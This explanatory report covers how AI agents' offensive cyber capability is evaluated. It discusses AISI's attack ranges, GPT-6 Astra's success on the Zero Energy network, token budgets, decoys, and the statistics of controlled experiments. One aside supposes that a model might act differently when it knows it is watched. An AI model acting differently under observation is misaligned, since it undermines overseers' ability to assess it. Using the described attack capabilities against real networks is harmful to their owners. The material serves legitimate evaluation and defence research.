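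Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. The designers planted no weaknesses, and some challenges may require the agent to discover a previously unknown one.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The average of the four tiers nearly tripled, from 11.5% to 33%, and more than half of that gain came from the Easy tier. The rise on Hard suggests that Astra also got better at solving harder challenges. Both models scored zero on Elite, but one may still be closer to solving those challenges, because a model that makes a lot of progress on a challenge can still fail it.

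GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The designers' difficulty tiers evidently didn't match how hard the challenges were for this model, so Astra's gain on the Hard tier is weaker evidence of a new ability than one might expect from the tier's name.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has built a series of cyber ranges and run successive models on them. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI explains that experts arranged the vulnerabilities in each range into a chain that begins once the attacker has access to the network.

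AISI first tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed either range, so a pass-or-fail test would have given the oldest and newest models the same score. AISI also counted the steps each model completed, which can show progress long before any model finishes a range.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI published results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

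| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, August 2024 to February 2026 | Never completed | Never completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April results | Completed at least once | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May results | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May results | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5, but this is weak evidence that it was better. With ten attempts each, two models with the same true success rate of 45% would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, which test skills such as web exploitation and cryptography separately, GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than the earlier Mythos Preview (71.4% against 68.6%).

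Completion rates on long chains also magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent has the same chance q of completing each step and gets one try at each, it completes n steps with probability q^n. To complete 32 steps in 30% of attempts, it needs a q of about 96.3%, and to complete them in 60% of attempts, it needs about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would thus double the completion rate. Real steps aren't equally hard and agents can often retry, so these figures are only rough.

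The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. The newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower's 7 steps in 30% of attempts. By the same formula, that corresponds to a q of about 84%, compared with 98.4% on The Last Ones, so the steps on the shorter range must have been harder.

A range's difficulty may not come from its theme either. Cooling Tower is about industrial equipment, but the first Mythos Preview got stuck on its ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

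Capability can also improve between versions of a model with the same name. Of the two versions of Mythos Preview tested, only the newer one completed Cooling Tower, a difference that a table with one row per model name would hide. AISI points out that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release.

### How the budget changes the rate of progress

A model can also seem better than an earlier one because the testers let it work for longer. AISI limits the number of tokens a model may process in each attempt. The limit for Mythos Preview was 100 million, but AISI's averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stop at 10 million. Over the range AISI tested, models made more progress as the limit rose, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

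Comparing an old model's result at 10 million tokens with a new model's at 100 million would mix the effect of the newer model with the effect of the larger budget. Giving both models the same budget removes that problem, but the size of the budget can still affect the result. Suppose an old model completes 8 steps with a small budget and 10 with a large one, while a new model completes 10 and 22. The new model leads by 2 steps with the small budget and by 12 with the large one. In this example, the new model differs mostly in how well it uses additional tokens, which a test with only the small budget would not show.

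AISI made the same point about its other tests in *More compute, more capability*, which found that raising the limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, without a limit, models would also succeed so often on AISI's narrow tasks that AISI could no longer reliably estimate their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, and estimating it requires some tasks that the model fails.

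### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

By late 2026, AISI needed a harder range. It built Zero Energy over five months with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The agent starts with access to the network but no login. The designers gave it only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

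Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its designers planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra.

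| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, and one that succeeds in eleven out of eleven could have a rate as low as 72%. The strength of the evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures depends on the number of attempts, but ten failures in a row would be enough to rule out a success rate above about 31%. The difference between Sol and the Astra models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

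The models' underlying ability may not have jumped as abruptly as their scores. If an attack takes 20 steps, an agent that completes each step with 80% reliability succeeds in about 1% of runs, while one with 99% reliability succeeds in about 82%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap when a range is scored only by its final goal. The number of obstacles GPT-5.6 Sol overcame before it failed would help show whether ability rose steadily or abruptly.

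AISI has other evidence of a new ability. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, but those had planted routes, so a model could complete them without original research. The best comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy itself, where known techniques were evidently not enough for that model.

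The token budget also affected these results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which would buy about 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. AISI's averages for GPT-4o cover 10 million tokens, and with that limit GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed every time.

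A mistake in the range's router settings made the start easier than AISI had intended, because the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing hosts. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login.

The fault let the models skip part of the attack, so their success is weaker evidence that an outsider could break into this network through the outer defences AISI meant to test. Using the fault was still legitimate, since a real network may also have a badly configured router. The comparison between models is less affected, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

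The result also doesn't show how the Astra models compare with Claude Mythos Preview, because AISI's comparison on Zero Energy covered only the three OpenAI models, and Mythos Preview's results come from different ranges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, which may be true but can't be confirmed from this comparison. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

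### Looking for a weakness that nobody planted

When a model fails on The Last Ones, testers know that a route existed and the model didn't complete it. On Zero Energy, testers couldn't have told from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone whether a route existed. The Astra models' 23 successes showed that there was a route with the faulty router in place. Once AISI fixes the fault, a model may fail because no route exists.

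This removes much of the presumption of guilt that Liu and colleagues criticise. The agent has to find out which parts of the network, if any, belong to the real attack surface, and the designers can't guarantee that it will find something. It may still assume that a solution exists, because it is given a goal without being told that the goal may be unreachable.

In a range with decoys, the designers plant false evidence and can count how often an agent follows it. In Zero Energy, true evidence is scarce, but nobody has deliberately made a secure service look vulnerable. An agent can therefore solve the range through patient experiment without showing that it can resist deception. Patience might even hurt it against a decoy like AgentSnare, which generates whatever the agent looks for next. However, Astra usually got past Tracebit's traps, though it progressed much more slowly than without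 them.

As with the university network that ARTEMIS searched, testers can't calculate recall on Zero Energy, because nobody has a complete list of its weaknesses.

In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, every model scored near the maximum when looking for a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, unknown flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Neither test shows which models are better, because the first was too easy for all of them and the second too hard.

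Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* describes the easy test as a search for planted vulnerabilities in a small section of code, and the difficult one as a search for new vulnerabilities in a large section. The models may have failed the difficult test because the vulnerabilities were new or because they had much more code to read. Testing the same models on planted vulnerabilities in the large section would show how much of the drop in performance came from size alone.

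### When a test stops separating the models

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. But AISI says in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), "It was solved the first time we used it". The Astra models' success rate was at its maximum from the start, but time and cost still separate them. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's time and about 40% of its money. Time and cost are therefore useful measures even after success rates reach 100%, although a faster success doesn't show that a model could break into a harder network.

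Cochise, a study from May 2026, shows a range near the same limit. Each of the two models it tested took over all three of the network's domains, which are separately administered groups of accounts and machines, in 3 of 5 runs. A 60% success rate is not yet saturation, but no harder target remains once a model has taken every domain, so a better model can only show its advantage by succeeding more often or faster. Five runs are too few to measure that well. Three successes in 5 are compatible with any true rate from about 15% to 95%, so the two models could be very different and still get the same result.

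ExploitBench, also from May 2026, keeps the environment fixed and grades how deep an exploit goes. Making a program crash, for example, ranks below making it run code of the attacker's choice. These grades can distinguish between two models that both fail to take full control. Because the environment is the same for every grade, a higher score can't come from a larger or smaller network to search. But the score is also little evidence of whether the model would have picked the right program to attack.

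OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves the benchmark no room to measure further progress. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen some of the test material in training and partly relied on memory. It therefore built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

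On the newer set, Astra gained control of the running code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two unreported vulnerabilities. These finds are better evidence of progress than the 100% result, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that wasn't public. However, OpenAI was assessing its own model, and it ran Astra in a special-access configuration rather than the default one.

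### A defender who reacts

The ranges described so far have no active defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, has three tiers and adds an agent that defends the network. Such a range tests how an attacker responds when it loses access it has already gained or finds a route closed halfway through, which a longer chain of vulnerabilities can't test.

Speed then affects the success rate. Suppose Zero Energy had defenders with a 10% chance of noticing and expelling the attacker in each hour. An attack that took GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours would survive about 20% of the time, while one that took GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would survive about 1% of the time. Two models that both solve the undefended range every time would be far apart on the defended one. (A model might also change its behaviour if it knew that somebody was watching, perhaps by working more slowly.)

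A defending agent also makes progress harder to measure. If the attacker and defender both improve, the attacker's success rate can stay the same. Testers who want to know whether attackers have improved need to run the old and new ones against the same defender. If they change the defender too, the results show only how the balance between the two has shifted, though people who defend networks may care more about that.

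### From a range to a real network

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's view that its Zero Energy findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might improve the results. The findings are therefore a conservative estimate of what the models can do under the test's conditions, but not a minimum for success against real companies, because some of those conditions helped the attacker.

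| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect, compared with a real company network |
|---|---|
| No people or AI systems responded to alerts | Easier than where a security team is watching |
| Windows protections that isolate sensitive data, including stored logins, were off | Easier than where they are on |
| The router fault opened internal systems | Easier than a correctly isolated network |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network, but many companies are further behind |
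| No real users and no neglected old systems | Harder, because there was less for an attacker to take advantage of |
| No internet access for the model | Harder, because it couldn't look anything up |
| No cloud services | Unclear, because the attack surface is different |

AISI switched off the Windows protections because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The automatic protection on each machine stayed on and didn't stop the Astra models. But nobody was there to follow up alerts, so the range couldn't show whether the attacks were quiet enough to escape notice. An attack lasting many hours would at least give a security team time to react.

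These conditions affect the results in different directions, and nobody has measured how much each one matters, so the NCSC draws a limited conclusion. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

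Haigh does think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. This is a weaker claim than the one he rejects, because it requires only that some networks are less secure than Zero Energy and that nobody is watching them closely, which is easy to believe. The test can't measure that share because it involved only one network, and running the models on it more often wouldn't help.

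Another difference between tests on a range and real attacks is that AISI disabled the models' own safeguards. According to Mathur, AISI lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers a real attacker would still face, along with gaining initial access and avoiding or outpacing any defenders. Safeguards are a weaker barrier in open models, because users can remove them.

How soon an open model will match Astra is uncertain. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that open models are 4 to 6 months behind, so comparable ones will probably appear during 2027. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But its comparison covered capabilities up to February 2026, and AISI said it couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Astra's jump on Zero Energy came later still, so the 2027 forecast extends the trend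 beyond AISI's evidence.

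## How could an experiment isolate the effect of environment complexity?

AISI's ranges differ in length, in their defences and in whether the designers planted a route, so nobody can trace a model's failure on one of them to a single difference. Studies that add services to a host have a smaller version of this problem. Mai and colleagues, for example, drew a separate random sample of hosts for each tier. A cleaner experiment would put the same vulnerabilities in every tier and vary benign services, vulnerable services and decoys separately.

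### Building matched hosts

Such an experiment could start with 30 vulnerabilities, as many as TermiBench has. Testers would install each vulnerability on 12 hosts, one for each combination of zero, three or seven benign services, zero or two additional vulnerable services, and zero or two decoys. This factorial design needs 360 hosts, fewer than TermiBench's 510. Because each vulnerability appears in all 12 combinations, an unusually easy one raises success in all of them.

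The experiment needs to test at least three different numbers of benign services because the success rate may not fall steadily as they are added. An agent with time to try three services does just as well when testers add two benign ones to a single target, but it may do much worse when they add seven.

Extra vulnerable services give the agent more ways in, so testers should record separately whether it exploited the service that appears on all 12 hosts. They should also give the agent the same instructions on every host and ask it to find every weakness. Happe and Cito describe how models kept taking the same simple routes on a practice machine with several weaknesses, which led a later study to give each type of weakness its own machine.

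A decoy is also one more service to investigate. To measure the effect of deception itself, testers have to compare adding two decoys with adding two benign services, not with adding nothing.

Testers could use patched copies of the other 29 vulnerable programs as the benign services. Every program would then be vulnerable on some hosts and patched on others, so an agent couldn't find the target just by looking for unusual software.

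Testers should run two checks before the experiment. First, they should confirm that a known working exploit succeeds against the target on all 360 hosts, which shows that the added services haven't broken the target. Then they should have agents attack the same hosts with every intended weakness patched. These patched hosts are negative controls, so any break-in reveals a weakness in a service that the testers thought was sound.

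Testers should also randomise the addresses, ports and order of services for each run, because an agent that works down a list might otherwise always reach the target first. Happe and Cito recommend randomising usernames, hostnames, passwords and file paths as well, so that a model can't rely on details it saw in training.

Each run should start from a clean state. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, one attack tool kept its results from earlier runs, and only 2 of the 400 runs started without them. The study estimates that these results shortened each run by 5 to 30 seconds and didn't change the number of steps, but passwords kept from earlier runs could have a much larger effect. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by restoring the attacking machine to a clean copy and resetting the target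 before each run.

### Setting distractors by an explicit number

Outside security, *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) generates office tasks with a set number of distractors, such as outdated figures, near-matching records and files the agent isn't allowed to read. The paper compares a configuration with 3 to 5 distractors per task and one with 3 to 10. A task counts as hard if an agent's average score over eight runs is below 0.30. For Claude Opus 4.6, 10% of tasks were hard in the first configuration and 39% in the second.

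The distractors may account for only part of that increase. The second configuration also had more complicated tasks and vaguer requests, and the system generated a separate set of tasks for it instead of adding distractors to the existing ones. Noronha and colleagues wanted to show that they could control difficulty, which doesn't require separating its causes. The same software could run a matched experiment by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the number of distractors.

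Their quality checks show that a faulty environment can easily look like a hard one. Before repairs, 57% of the 350 tasks in the second configuration were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair, which also removed 70 tasks, the figure was 39%. Human inspectors checked that the answer was reachable in every remaining task and that no distractor blocked all valid routes to it.

AutoGym can also adjust its settings to a model's results, making a type of task harder once the success rate exceeds 80% and easier if it drops below 30%. This is useful for training, but in a comparison between models, the stronger ones would face more distractors. The levels therefore have to be the same for every model and fixed in advance. Roh and colleagues took a similar precaution in their redirection study by rating their 20 new tasks as easy, medium or hard before running any of them.

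### Should the budget grow with the number of services?

If an agent gets 80 steps on a host with one service, testers have to decide how many it gets on a host with eight.

| Budget rule | Steps with one service | Steps with eight services | What a fall in success includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80 | 80 | Less time per service, poor choices, confusion from extra output |
| Proportional | 80 | 640 | Mostly confusion, getting stuck on the wrong service, or stopping too early |

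A fixed budget is better for estimating what an attacker can achieve with a given amount of money, while a proportional budget is better for testing whether extra services harm an agent that has enough time. However, under a proportional budget, an agent that recognises the target immediately could spend all 640 steps on it, so it might succeed more often as testers add services. A limit of 80 steps per service would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the agent's choice between targets.

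One set of runs can provide results for both rules if testers allow 640 steps, don't tell the agent its limit, and record the step at which it succeeds. Successes within the first 80 steps count under the fixed rule. This is an approximation, because an agent that knew it had only 80 steps might have worked differently.

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models search the same 70 test instances under a fixed budget, both with and without decoys, which were harmless pieces of code that looked vulnerable. The decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities found by 38.7% to 60.4%, depending on the model. However, the agents searched source code instead of attacking network services.

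Agents spent 30.6% to 51.5% of the tokens they generated on checking decoys. If what they found was proportional to the effort left for real code, this would explain most of the loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to this diverted effort. An experiment could test that explanation by giving agents enough extra budget to replace what they spent on decoys. Any remaining loss would need another explanation.

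### A model for the results

The odds of success are p/(1−p), where p is the probability of success. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds, which are 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about −1.4 at 20%. Testers could describe the results of the experiment as a sum on this scale:

log-odds of success = a − d + (s_B + u_B)·B + (s_V + u_V)·V + (s_D + u_D)·D

- a is the model's ability, measured from the average model, and d is the difficulty of the vulnerability.
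- B, V and D are the numbers of benign services, additional vulnerable services and decoys.
- Each s is a slope, the average change in log-odds for every service of that kind.
- Each u is the amount by which one model's slope differs from the average.

If benign services lower success, s_B is negative. The difference s_D − s_B measures how much more a decoy lowers success than an ordinary harmless service does. Further terms can test whether a slope changes as services are added, or whether decoys have a different effect on a host with many services.

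To find out whether stronger models suffer less from clutter, testers can split u_B into a part that depends on ability and a remainder:

u_B = g·a + remainder.

If the coefficient g is positive, each added benign service lowers the log-odds of success less for stronger models. A g of zero means that ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on simple and crowded hosts.

Two papers have used statistical models of this kind. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses agent benchmarks with a sum of terms for the task, the model, the harness and the interactions between them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the best-fitting of several statistical models let the effect of ability vary between environments.

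The choice of scale matters because the same slope can produce very different falls in percentage points. The table assumes that every benign service lowers the log-odds by 0.2.

| Success with no benign services | Success with seven | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| 1% | 0.2% | Less than 1 point |

The model that starts at 80% loses more percentage points than the one that starts at 20%, but it keeps a larger share of its successes. Either model could therefore seem more affected, even though both have the same slope. A paper that claims stronger models are more robust has to state which scale it is using.

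The top and bottom rows show ceiling and floor effects. Near 100% or 0%, even a large change in log-odds barely changes the success rate, so a test can miss it. If a model always succeeds or always fails, the data don't limit how extreme its log-odds could be, and they provide very little information about its slope. Hardy and colleagues use statistical methods that keep such estimates from becoming extreme, but these methods can't supply the missing information. Testers need vulnerabilities that the models exploit perhaps 20% to 80% of the time on the simplest host. Testers should choose these vulnerabilities using a separate set of trial runs, because one that looked easy by luck will probably look harder the next time, even if nothing else changes.

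Partial credit can help when success rates are near zero, as counting completed steps did on AISI's ranges. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested ten models on ten practice machines. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any machine. When each challenge was divided into checkpoints, the models' average completion ranged from 5% to 35%. An experiment on the effect of benign services should have separate checkpoints for choosing the right service and exploiting it, since benign services could affect one without the other.

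Partial credit needs reliable marking. In each pair of language models tested, one summarised the logs and the other marked them. The best pair agreed with human markers almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. But with one of the summarising models, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking.

### What best-of-five scoring does to a decline

Suppose benign services halve the single-attempt success rates of a strong and a weak agent on the same target. If the attempts are independent, best-of-five scoring will show a proportionally smaller drop for the strong agent than for the weak one.

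| Agent and score | Without benign services | With benign services | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, single attempt | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Strong, best of five | 99.97% | 92% | 8 points |
| Weak, single attempt | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Weak, best of five | 67% | 41% | 26 points |

Best-of-five scoring (pass@5) hides most of the strong agent's decline and exaggerates the weak agent's, because it magnifies small changes when single-attempt success is below about 33% and shrinks them above that. A study that reports only pass@5 could therefore conclude that stronger models cope better with clutter, even though both agents lost half of their successes. In log-odds, the strong agent's decline is more than twice as large as the weak agent's (1.8 against 0.8).

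Testers who have made five attempts can avoid this by fitting the model to every attempt and reporting pass@5 separately.

### How many runs are enough?

Testers might want to detect a drop from 50% to 40% between two tiers. They usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and ask for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With independent trials, each tier needs

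n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 50 trials per tier, the number of hosts Mai and colleagues used in each of their larger tiers, testers could reliably detect a drop from 50% only if the rate fell to about 24% or lower. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 trials per tier.

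Thirteen runs on each of 30 vulnerabilities provide less information than 390 independent trials, because runs on the same vulnerability tend to have similar results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the vulnerabilities' success rates were spread that way, the 390 runs would measure average success on vulnerabilities of this kind only as precisely as 78 independent trials would. In real question sets with related questions, Miller found standard errors up to three times as large as those calculated by treating the questions as independent.

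Matching reduces the problem because testers can compare each vulnerability with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The remaining problem depends on how much the effect of clutter varies from one vulnerability to another. The table applies Miller's formula for matched comparisons to 30 vulnerabilities and a drop from 50% to 40%, with the same spread of difficulty.

| Variation in the drop between vulnerabilities (standard deviation) | Runs per vulnerability in each tier | Runs per tier |
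|---|---|---|
| None | About 9 | 270 |
| 10 points | About 12 | 360 |
| 15 points | About 21 | 630 |
| 20 points | No number is enough | – |

In the last row, repeating runs measures the same 30 drops more precisely but can't show whether 30 other vulnerabilities would behave similarly, so testers would need more vulnerabilities. Without matching, they would need far more, at least 130 different ones in each tier, however often they repeated the runs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can estimate these requirements by simulation when results are correlated because of shared difficulty.

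Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps, based on averages in the papers they reviewed rather than a power calculation. Five runs on each of 30 matched vulnerabilities could, at best, detect drops of about 13 points or more. Al-Kaswan and colleagues made only three runs per challenge because of cost, but they report little variation between runs in pilot tests.

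Comparing the drops in two models' success rates takes more data than measuring one model's drop, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four success rates instead of two. To detect a 10-percentage-point difference between the drops, testers would need up to about 785 independent trials per tier for each model. Estimating g also requires many models. With only five, the correlation between ability and slope would have to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

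Showing that clutter has no effect is even harder. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance the largest difference that will count as no difference. If testers set that limit at 5 points and clutter truly had no effect, they would need about 1,700 independent trials per tier for an 80% chance of confirming that the difference is within the limit. The same study compares two samples from one model, where no real difference can exist. In a clutter experiment, testers could run one tier twice with new random addresses. If the two sets of results differed by more than chance could explain, something other than clutter would be affecting the scores.

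Adding more vulnerabilities also doesn't solve the problem of differences between harnesses. Hardy and colleagues measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only real differences. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the scores for the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A clutter experiment with one harness can therefore show how each model performs in that harness, but general claims about the models require tests with several harnesses.

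### The cost, and the case for messier tests

The factorial design saves runs because each run contributes to several comparisons. Half of the 360 hosts have decoys, so every run helps measure the effect of decoys. Three runs per host would give 1,080 runs per model. Each vulnerability would then have 12 runs at each level of benign services, and 18 runs with decoys and 18 without. This is enough if the factors don't strongly change each other's effects.

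Al-Kaswan and colleagues spent about $70 to run ten models once on each of ten challenges, or $0.70 per run. At that price, the experiment's 1,080 runs per model would cost about $760. A budget proportional to the number of services could multiply this by about six, since the average host has just over six. Stronger models and longer attacks cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, 1,080 runs would cost about $180,000 and take nearly two years if they ran one after another.

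Building the environments would also be a problem, as Zero Energy took five months to build and the design needs 12 versions of every host. On a large range, testers may be able to change only one thing, such as whether it contains decoys. Ten runs with decoys and ten without would reliably detect only a huge effect, roughly a drop from 80% to 25%.

A factorial experiment that varies the number of services assumes that this number captures most of what makes an environment complex. Happe and Cito argue that clean, separate test cases miss much of real security work. Attackers may have to combine several weaknesses, an exploit may crash the machine they need next, and ordinary users may do something insecure that opens an attack route. Adding one service to such a network can create or close several routes, so its effect depends on what else the network contains.

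Conde and colleagues found that the ranking of agents on realistic targets can shift substantially with the target's complexity, structure and mix of vulnerabilities. They recommend reporting results for each target as well as overall. One of their web applications has 60 known vulnerabilities, which makes it useful for measuring how widely an agent searches. But it differs from their other targets in so many ways that a change in ranking couldn't be attributed to any one of them.

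Messy environments are also harder to score. Happe and Cito describe a practice network with five Windows servers and dozens of possible attack paths. As on Zero Energy, testers can't calculate recall there and can only count the accounts and machines an agent takes over.

Testers can use the two kinds of environment together. They could estimate the slopes on the matched hosts, use those slopes to predict an agent's success on a realistic network, and publish the prediction before running the agent there. If the agent did much worse than predicted, testers might find in its logs what the simple hosts had left out, such as a login it needed from another machine or a service that crashed halfway through the attack.
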